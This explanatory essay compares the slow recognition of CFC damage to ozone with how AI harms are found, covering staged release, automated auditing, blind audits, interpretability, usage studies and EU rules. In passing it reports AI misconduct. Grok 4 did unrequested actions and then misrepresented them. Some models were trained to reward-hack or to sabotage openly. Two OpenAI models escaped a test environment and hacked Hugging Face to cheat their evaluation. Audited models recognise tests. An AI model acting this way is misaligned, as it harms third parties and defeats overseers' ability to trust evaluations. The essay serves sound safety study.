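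The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, and this exemption may delay recovery. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The actual figure is now about 3.6%, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The study puts the new date at about 2073. The 2022 assessment gave 2040, and a seven-year delay is too short to explain the gap, so the two probably define recovery differently.

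Correcting a harm also requires people to keep measuring it after they act. A few years ago, atmospheric scientists noticed that CFCs were not declining as fast as they should and traced the excess emissions to China, whose government then acted. Yet in November 2026, the countries in the treaty could not agree on how to set up more monitoring stations in regions that have few.

### The case for learning by release

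OpenAI is the best-known advocate of releasing AI models to find their faults, then correcting those faults quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the best way to handle deployment problems is "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

The argument for gradual release is that some faults of a general-purpose model appear only in use. Releasing gradually stronger models reveals those faults while the models are still too weak to do great damage. The developer can then repair each fault, add a test for it and start the next model with better tests. Gradual release also gives the public and governments time to adjust. Keeping a model in the laboratory for years would postpone the surprises and make them larger.

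The history of CFCs supports the first step, since scientists discovered the danger to ozone only after decades of use. The GPT-4o episode supports the rest fairly well, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days and changed how it tests for sycophancy. But the argument holds only if the harm done before the correction is small and the correction ends it. Altman accepted that the balance between the benefits and dangers of release could shift, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

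### Users multiplied by days

A harm that lasts only a few days can still reach a great many people. A simple measure of exposure is

exposure = users × days

Suppose 200 million people use a chatbot each day, and its developer takes four days to withdraw a faulty version. The total exposure is 800 million user-days. A product with 50,000 daily users would take about 44 years to reach that total, which is about the time between 1930 and Molina and Rowland's paper. If one user-day in 100,000 leads to serious harm, those four days of use lead to 8,000 cases.

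Withdrawing the faulty version after one day would reduce this to 2,000 cases. Releasing it to only 1% of users for the same four days would reduce it to 80, so a small initial release can protect people better than a very quick repair. But this works only if the developer recognises the harm in those 80 cases, and OpenAI had tried its update on a small number of users without recognising the problem.

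The calculation also assumes that harm grows in proportion to exposure, with no safe dose. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how US radiation rules have made the same assumption about cancer since the 1950s. Critics prefer models with a threshold below which radiation is harmless. Nobody knows which pattern fits flattery. A thousand people flattered for a day each have the same total exposure as one person flattered for almost three years, but they may come to much less harm.

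### DuPont's case for waiting

DuPont also thought there would be time to correct a mistake. It expected the harm to come slowly, whereas AI developers expect to act quickly. DuPont explained its reasoning in a September 1986 position statement signed by Joseph Glas, the director of its Freon division.

The company had argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that further regulation should wait for more research, because the theory predicted that ozone would decline gradually over a long period and research seemed likely to settle the scientific questions fairly soon. Some evidence supported waiting. Measurements showed no lasting change in total global ozone over 20 years. World production of CFCs had fallen after the United States and some other countries restricted their use in spray cans, and it stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983.

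By 1986 research had made the atmosphere look more complicated, and DuPont concluded that an adequate understanding was still many years away. CFC production had returned to its earlier level. The company now thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide and supported a treaty to do so. It deserves some credit for changing its position, but its original argument had depended on research finishing before the harm became serious, which did not happen.

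Waiting also committed the world to future harm, because about 60% of the CFC-12 that escapes is still in the air half a century later. At their 1972 rate, factories would have made 6.5 million tonnes of it in the 13 years between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty. If a company stops selling such a gas only when the damage appears, most of the later damage will come from gas it has already sold.

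Scientists had expected a gradual decline, but over Antarctica, reactions on cloud particles destroyed ozone far faster than the models predicted. DuPont's figure for total global ozone was poorly suited to revealing this because the hole found in the 1980s covered only about 20 million square kilometres, or 4% of the Earth's surface. Losing a third of the ozone there for two months would lower the yearly global average by only about 0.2%. DuPont issued its statement 16 months after the Halley paper was published, but did not mention Antarctica.

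The delay did not produce a ready replacement either. DuPont had identified several possible substitutes by 1980, but neither customers nor regulators gave it a reason to develop them. In 1986 it still expected to need about five years for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment. An AI company that has kept the previous version of its model is much closer to having a replacement.

### Where AI has the same weaknesses

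The closest AI equivalent to gas already in the air is a model whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and a suitable computer can run the model. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. People can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Unlike CFC-12, the copies don't decay, though they may matter less as defences improve and newer models overtake them.

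Withdrawing a model that runs only on its developer's computers is much easier, but it does not reverse what users have already done. Someone who quits a job on Saturday because a chatbot praised a hopeless business plan does not get the job back when the developer restores the old model on Monday.

Averages can mislead AI developers as they misled DuPont. Suppose an update raises the well-being of 99.85% of users by one point on some scale and lowers that of the other 0.15% by 100 points. The average still rises by about 0.85 points, but with 500 million users, 750,000 people would be much worse off.

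An equivalent of the Antarctic clouds is harder to identify, because it would be a reaction that nobody expects. It might come from AI agents interacting with one another. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while a thousand can form almost 500,000. If a failure depends on two particular agents meeting, a small trial could miss it even if it became common after a wide release. A good record at small scale is therefore less reassuring than it seems, although this arithmetic does not show that such a failure exists.

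### Fast harms and slow ones

How much a quick correction achieves depends on how soon the harm appears and whether it ends with the model:

| Kind of harm | Example | What a quick correction achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, and ends with the model | Flattering replies | Stops most of the harm within days |
| Fast, and continues without the developer | Misuse of published weights | Very little, because old copies still work |
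| Slow, and spread across society | Loss of skill or dependence on AI | Little, because people notice it late |

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* is mainly about slow harms. It compares AI with PFAS, persistent industrial chemicals found in waterproof clothing, food packaging and people's blood. For decades, US regulators concentrated on poisonings that appeared within days or weeks. Then better instruments began to detect traces of chemicals that had gone unnoticed, and research linked low doses to cancer and reproductive harm.

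The essay uses hiring software as an AI example. An applicant can see an outright rejection, but not that a program consistently ranks people like them a little lower. Suppose the program reduces one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. No individual applicant could tell, but a million applications from that group would produce 10,000 fewer interviews. A researcher would need records of roughly 13,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

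The PFAS story differs from that of CFCs in that, according to the essay, DuPont's toxicologists saw signs of liver enlargement in rats around 1961 and the company suppressed the evidence. Detecting harm inside a company does not give the public faster feedback if the company keeps the result secret. The essay predicts that AI companies will also be tempted to suppress evidence, and recommends separating the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of whether to accept it. DuPont's 1986 statement mixed the two questions by treating the absence of a measured ozone loss as a reason not to regulate.

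The essay acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A chemical's properties are stable, while a small change to a model can make it noticeably safer or more dangerous. Restricting a system that produces text may also restrict free expression. The essay is less convincing when it states that some AI harms will "surely" accumulate in ways that nobody can now imagine or measure. The history of chemicals makes that plausible, but the essay's own example is harm from hiring software, which people have already described and can measure.

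### A skill that faded within months

Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths during the examination. From then on, the doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

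The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of six percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

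The doctors may have become less attentive, or less practised, when they worked without the system. But this was an observational study, and something else could have changed, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. It covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, and three months is too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade. The system also did a single specialised task, so the result may not apply to people who use a chatbot for writing or programming.

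A test of the doctors and the AI working together could easily have missed the effect, because the AI can make up for the skill that its users lose. The loss shows when the AI is unavailable or makes a mistake. If the result is right, the harm appeared quickly and most of the lag was in detecting it. The paper came out in August 2025, almost three and a half years after the examinations ended in March 2022. In that time, ChatGPT launched and gained hundreds of millions of users.

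### New models every few months

Refrigerators could leak CFC-12 for decades after the factory had stopped using it. Developers replace AI models more often, which is an advantage because a fault found in only one model disappears when that model is retired. But a fault that comes from a shared method, such as training on users' approval, can pass from one model to the next.

Replacing models also makes slow effects harder to study. Suppose researchers follow a group of users for a year and need another year to analyse and publish the results, while the developer replaces its model every four months. OpenAI's releases of September and November 2026 were even closer together. The participants will have used three models during the year they were followed, and the first will be six generations old when the paper appears. The developer can fairly reply that the product has changed. But if the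 harm comes from relying on AI in general, the user's exposure continues through every new version.

CFC-12 was the same molecule in 1974 as in 1931, so Lovelock could compare the amount in the air with everything the industry had ever sold. Researchers cannot add up people's exposure to AI in the same way, because a day with one model is not equivalent to a day with another. They can still measure the people instead, for example by testing the same doctors without AI every year, but they would need to start early. Shanklin could recognise the ozone loss over Halley because observers had started recording ozone levels there in 1956, about 20 years before they began to fall.

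## Which methods can find a harm that nobody has named?

People can find a harm that nobody has named by exploring a model freely, using another model to probe it, reading its internal activity or studying how the public uses it. All of these methods depend on a person or a program recognising the result as harmful. Harms that exist only across a whole population are the hardest to find, because no single conversation contains them.

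### Testers without a checklist

In open-ended testing, people use a model however they like and write down anything strange. They have to decide case by case whether a surprise matters, whereas someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon knows what success would look like.

In 2024, some testers of ChatGPT's new voice said goodbye to it as if to a friend. They were not checking for emotional attachment, but their own odd behaviour helped prompt a study. In 2025, staff rightly thought that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable A/B test instead. A hunch is easy to overrule because there is no measurement behind it. A company could require somebody to investigate each hunch before release, which would cause some delay.

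People are also slow. A tester who holds 20 conversations an hour gets through 800 in a 40-hour week. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^800 ≈ 8%.

A hundred testers would almost certainly find the harm if they used the model as the public does, but a hundred programmers might never ask what a frightened teenager would ask. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend bringing in outsiders, who may see harms that developers overlook. They also suggest a portal where anyone can submit a fault and get credit for it. Benchmark designers would check the submissions and add them to later versions, so that everyone who uses the benchmark would test for them.

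### One model probing another

Automated auditing replaces the human tester with a model. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this, in October 2025. Its first tests covered 14 models and found deception and whistleblowing, among other problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

Petri uses three models. A person first writes a seed instruction describing the kind of situation to create. The auditor model then plays the user, invents any documents or computer tools the situation needs, and talks to the model being tested, called the target. Afterwards a judge model reads the transcript and scores it for faults.

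In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors ran each of 181 seed instructions on every target, which made 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Reading the transcripts behind an unusually high score for deceiving users revealed that xAI's Grok 4 model would do something nobody had asked for and then misrepresent it when questioned.

The auditor improvises, so it can reach situations that nobody planned, but it starts from people's ideas. Anthropic's staff brainstorm the seeds, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, and they include ideas that seem implausible for current models. The 70 newest seeds cover topics such as collusion between several models. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) notes that the results can depend on what background material researchers give the auditor, and that researchers first meant Petri for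 exploration and later extended it to measure how often a behaviour occurs.

Petri is less suited to measurement. Suppose a model lies whenever it gets the chance, and 10 of the 181 seeds give it one. It lies in about 6% of its transcripts. If someone adds 20 more such seeds, the figure rises to 15%, though the model is the same. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

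Target models also recognise many of these audits as tests. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a program that makes the auditor redo any implausible step. Together, the two changes lowered the rate of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the more realistic scenarios also hid the temptation to misbehave among ordinary material, and some models never noticed it. Anthropic explains that a later add-on, Dish, runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use.

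Audits are also short. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes experiments that limited the auditor to 30 turns. That is enough time to observe a lie, but not the sort of attachment that forms over months.

### How the list comes back

Petri starts from a list of seeds, and its standard judge scores the resulting transcripts on a list of 38 dimensions. Suppose a model gives fewer and fewer reasons for its advice as a conversation goes on, until users simply obey it. If none of the dimensions covers this, the scores won't reveal it. A researcher with hundreds of transcripts will probably read only those with the worst scores, and so miss the problem even though the auditor has found it.

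A general score helps find a harm that nobody has named because it isn't tied to a particular fault. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden faults, includes a method that runs 106 Petri scenarios three times each. A judge rates each of the 318 transcripts for how concerning it is and how bizarre the model's unprompted behaviour is. An AI agent that investigates the model then receives the 50 transcripts with the highest combined ratings.

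*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that the "concerning" score works well for comparing models. With reliable auditors and judges, its AUROC was above 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). But a judge model has learned what is concerning from what people have written, so it can catch an unlisted fault only if it looks bad. Someone asked in 1935 to list anything concerning about a working Freon refrigerator would have found nothing.

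Reading a random sample of transcripts does not rely on the judge. If a fault appears only in the three runs of one scenario, a random 50 of the 318 transcripts will include at least one of those runs about 40% of the time. This is better than a ranking that puts all three at the bottom, but a person still has to read the 50 transcripts and notice the fault.

Researchers can also compare the old and new versions of a model. They give both the same questions, group the differences between the answers and only then ask what each group means. Even if they have never heard of sycophancy, they can see that the new version praises far more business plans. The method cannot reveal a fault that both versions share.

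### Searching for a planted fault

In a blind audit, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model, and another group, or an AI agent, looks for the fault without knowing what it is. Airports sometimes test their screeners the same way, by hiding a dummy weapon in a suitcase. Because the researchers who planted the fault know what it is, they can check whether the auditors found it. This makes blind audits the only direct measurement of how well auditors find faults they have not been told about.

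Anthropic trained an AI model to do whatever it predicted its scoring system would reward. The model put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and had dozens of other odd habits. In 2025 Anthropic had four teams look for the single objective behind them. The three teams that could examine the model's training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

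An automated auditor without that data does much worse. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it found the motive less than 3% of the time, even with several tools for examining the model's internal activity. A newer tool raised this to 12 to 15%, so at least 85% of the time the auditor still missed a fault that was certainly there.

Audits do better when the fault is less subtle. "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", a January 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes a test on models trained to sabotage the company openly.

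In a blind audit, someone has to think of a fault before planting it, so the harm is unknown only to the auditors. The fault is also inside the model, so a skilled enough auditor could in principle find it. A chemist who received an unlabelled bottle of CFC-12 in 1930 could have identified the gas without learning that it would damage the ozone layer, because that damage happens in the stratosphere.

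### Reading internal activity

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Reading them could reveal something that never appears in the model's answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn activations into English.

The method uses two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation, h, and writes a short text about it. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training rewards both copies for reducing

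loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. A text that leaves out something important makes the rebuilding worse. Nobody tells the system which ideas to look for, so it can bring up one that is on no list.

After training, the texts contain enough information to reconstruct 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The rest is lost, and it could include signs of a harm.

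The method helped to explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Judging by the texts, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions but not the answers into English. People had already noticed the Russian replies, so the researchers were using the method to explain a known fault.

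In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the method's texts also showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. The lower rate in real conversations, which are not tests, is reassuring about the method.

The texts can be wrong. They sometimes include details that were not in the conversation, and these errors are easy to check. They might also contain a made-up motive, which is harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them in other ways. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation.

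On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons, including that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its products now rely on tools that translate models' internal activity into text, but the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full explanation a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

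Even a perfect version of this method would show only what the model represents. If a million people lose a skill because they rely on a model that answers honestly and well, the model's activations may contain no trace of the loss.

### Studying real use

Developers can look at what people do with a released model, but reading their conversations would invade their privacy. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying how people use a model without analysts reading the conversations. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Analysts see only the groups, and the system hides any that are too small to protect the people in them.

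Clio groups conversations by patterns in the data, so it works without a list of harms. It revealed a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to mass-produce spam for search engines. No single conversation clearly broke Anthropic's rules, and the abuse was visible only in the pattern across accounts. An analyst still had to recognize that pattern as abuse.

The privacy rule can hide rare harms. If an analyst samples a million conversations and the system hides any group of fewer than 1,000, a new kind of crisis that appears in 500 of them will stay hidden unless those conversations are placed in a larger group. Even then, the larger group's description may not mention the crisis.

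Conversation logs also leave out most of a user's life, including whether they took the advice, lost the job or stopped seeing friends. Anthropic has tried asking people directly, and its *Societal Impacts* page says that nearly 81,000 users took part in interviews about how they use AI and what they fear from it. Interviews let people bring up something the researchers had not thought of. But the participants were volunteers who still used Claude, so the study would tend to miss anyone who had stopped using it because it hurt them. Anthropic also offers a dataset to outside researchers, who may recognise different things as harmful.

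### Reports from people who were harmed

In incident reporting, the person who recognises the harm is usually the one who suffered it or the company that caused it, and neither has to explain how it happened. But a form that makes people choose from a menu of known harms can keep new ones from being reported, so it should leave room for a plain description.

The European Union opened three reporting channels in August 2026. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach of its AI law, businesses that build on a model can report its maker, and whistleblowers can report in confidence, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

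These channels opened soon after a case that showed the need for them. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that they did it to cheat on their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

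Incident reporting can reveal harms such as break-ins, where the victim can identify what happened. It is much weaker when nobody can connect the injury with the product. For example, a person who developed skin cancer in 1985 would not have thought to report a neighbour's refrigerator.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that releases a model to a few users first can find a fault before most people are exposed to it. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest of four sizes in February and the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

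If none of the n users in a trial comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For a trial of 10,000 users, that is three in 10,000, so if 500 million people then use the product, as many as 150,000 could be harmed. If a trial of a million users also found no serious harm, the figure would fall to 1,500.

The formula also works only if the harm appears during the trial and somebody recognises it, which did not happen with GPT-4o's flattery.

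Developers could also make more use of staged release by choosing the first users at random, so that everyone still waiting becomes a comparison group.

### Harms in the aggregate

Some effects appear only across many conversations. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers ideas from a language model for very short stories. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas better on average, but those stories also resembled one another more. Grading each story separately would have shown the improvement but not the similarity.

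The same thing can happen with errors. Suppose 1,000 banks each forecast next year's house prices, and a typical forecast is off by 10%. If the banks make independent mistakes, these mostly cancel, and the average forecast is off by only about 0.3%. If all the banks use the same model, nothing cancels and the average is off by the full 10%. In general, the typical error of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

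where σ is the typical error of one forecast, n is the number of banks and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the average forecast about ten times worse than independent errors do. A benchmark that scores forecasts one by one measures σ and gives no information about ρ. A new model could halve σ, pass every test with a better score than the old methods, and still leave the banks collectively worse off.

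To measure effects like these, researchers have to study people rather than transcripts. They can compare users with non-users, but the two groups differ in other ways, as the study of heavy ChatGPT users showed. Giving people access at random is better, but it works poorly when the effect spreads from users to everyone else, as it would with house prices or the job market, because the comparison group is then affected too.

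Researchers can reduce that problem by giving the model to whole schools or towns at a time, at a price in numbers. Pupils at one school resemble one another, so each additional pupil adds less information. With schools of 500 pupils and a correlation of only 0.02 between pupils at the same school, a study needs

1 + (500 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 11

times as many people. One that would have required 10,000 pupils in each group now requires about 110,000, or 220 schools.

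A population study also depends on a list, because researchers have to choose what to measure. That list can be much more general than a list of faults, with entries such as sleep, exam results, income and time spent with friends. Researchers can then notice that something has changed before they know why. They will also get false alarms, because with 200 measures and the usual 5% threshold, about ten would look different by chance. Any surprising result therefore needs repeating in new data.

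These records are most useful if they begin before the product spreads. Once almost everybody uses AI, there may be no comparison group left.

### Screening AI by its properties

Regulators can screen chemicals for persistence without knowing what harm they do. A similar screen for AI would ask how much damage an unknown fault could do, and leave open what the fault might be. Four properties seem relevant:

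| Property | A possible measure | Popular chatbot | Rarely used model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Number of weekly users | High | Low |
| Irreversibility | What remains after the developer withdraws it | Moderate | High |
| Dependence | How users manage without it for a week | Unknown until someone measures it | Probably low |
| Shared reliance | Share of decisions in one field that rest on one model | Possibly high | Low |

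Parts of this already exist in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its reach, measured partly by whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act's criteria do not include dependence.

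Researchers have studied shared reliance directly. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that when firms all adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each firm alone.

Such a screen would flag every popular product, so it would not help a company decide where to look. Popularity is also not a fault, and a rule that penalized it would deprive people of useful products.

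The objection is strongest if a flag leads to a ban, and weaker if it only obliges somebody to keep measuring. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires social media platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, which does not imply that all large platforms are dangerous. It would also be feasible to study every AI model with hundreds of millions of users, because there are only a small number of them, whereas a screen for persistent chemicals can flag millions of compounds.

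A screen based on reach has a different weakness, which is that it can flag a substance too late. CFC-12 would have passed in 1935 and failed in 1960, when a great deal of it was already in the air. A developer could estimate future reach instead, but General Motors would probably not have predicted the use of CFC-12 in spray cans.

### The EU's rule on unlisted risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one of the few official documents that tell companies to look for risks beyond those on a list. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for makers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act.

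The Code names four risks that these companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To identify others, the companies must also list possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using information about the model, similar models and past incidents. They then decide which of these risks count as systemic by considering, for example, how fast each harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

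The Code uses irreversibility and reach to judge risks that somebody has already written down. Its evaluation rules come closer to a search for unnamed harms, because they require open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The Code also requires companies to monitor models after release and report serious incidents, with the first report due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

A company could satisfy the process on paper by holding one meeting and adding nothing to the list. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it searched in good faith, because an honest search may also find nothing. Regulators can more easily check who did open-ended testing, how many hours they spent on it, and what happened to their odd findings.

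The EU has been able to enforce the rules behind the Code only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, though Stan reports that the unit responsible has just 36 people. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office also asked companies whose models pose systemic risk about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

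Official guidance so far covers responsibility for risks in more detail than how to discover them. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, interprets the part of the Code on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. It distinguishes four duties: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. Under the Code, the people with these duties must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a company gave one of them the job of following up unexplained results, there would at least be someone to investigate an odd finding like the testers' goodbyes.
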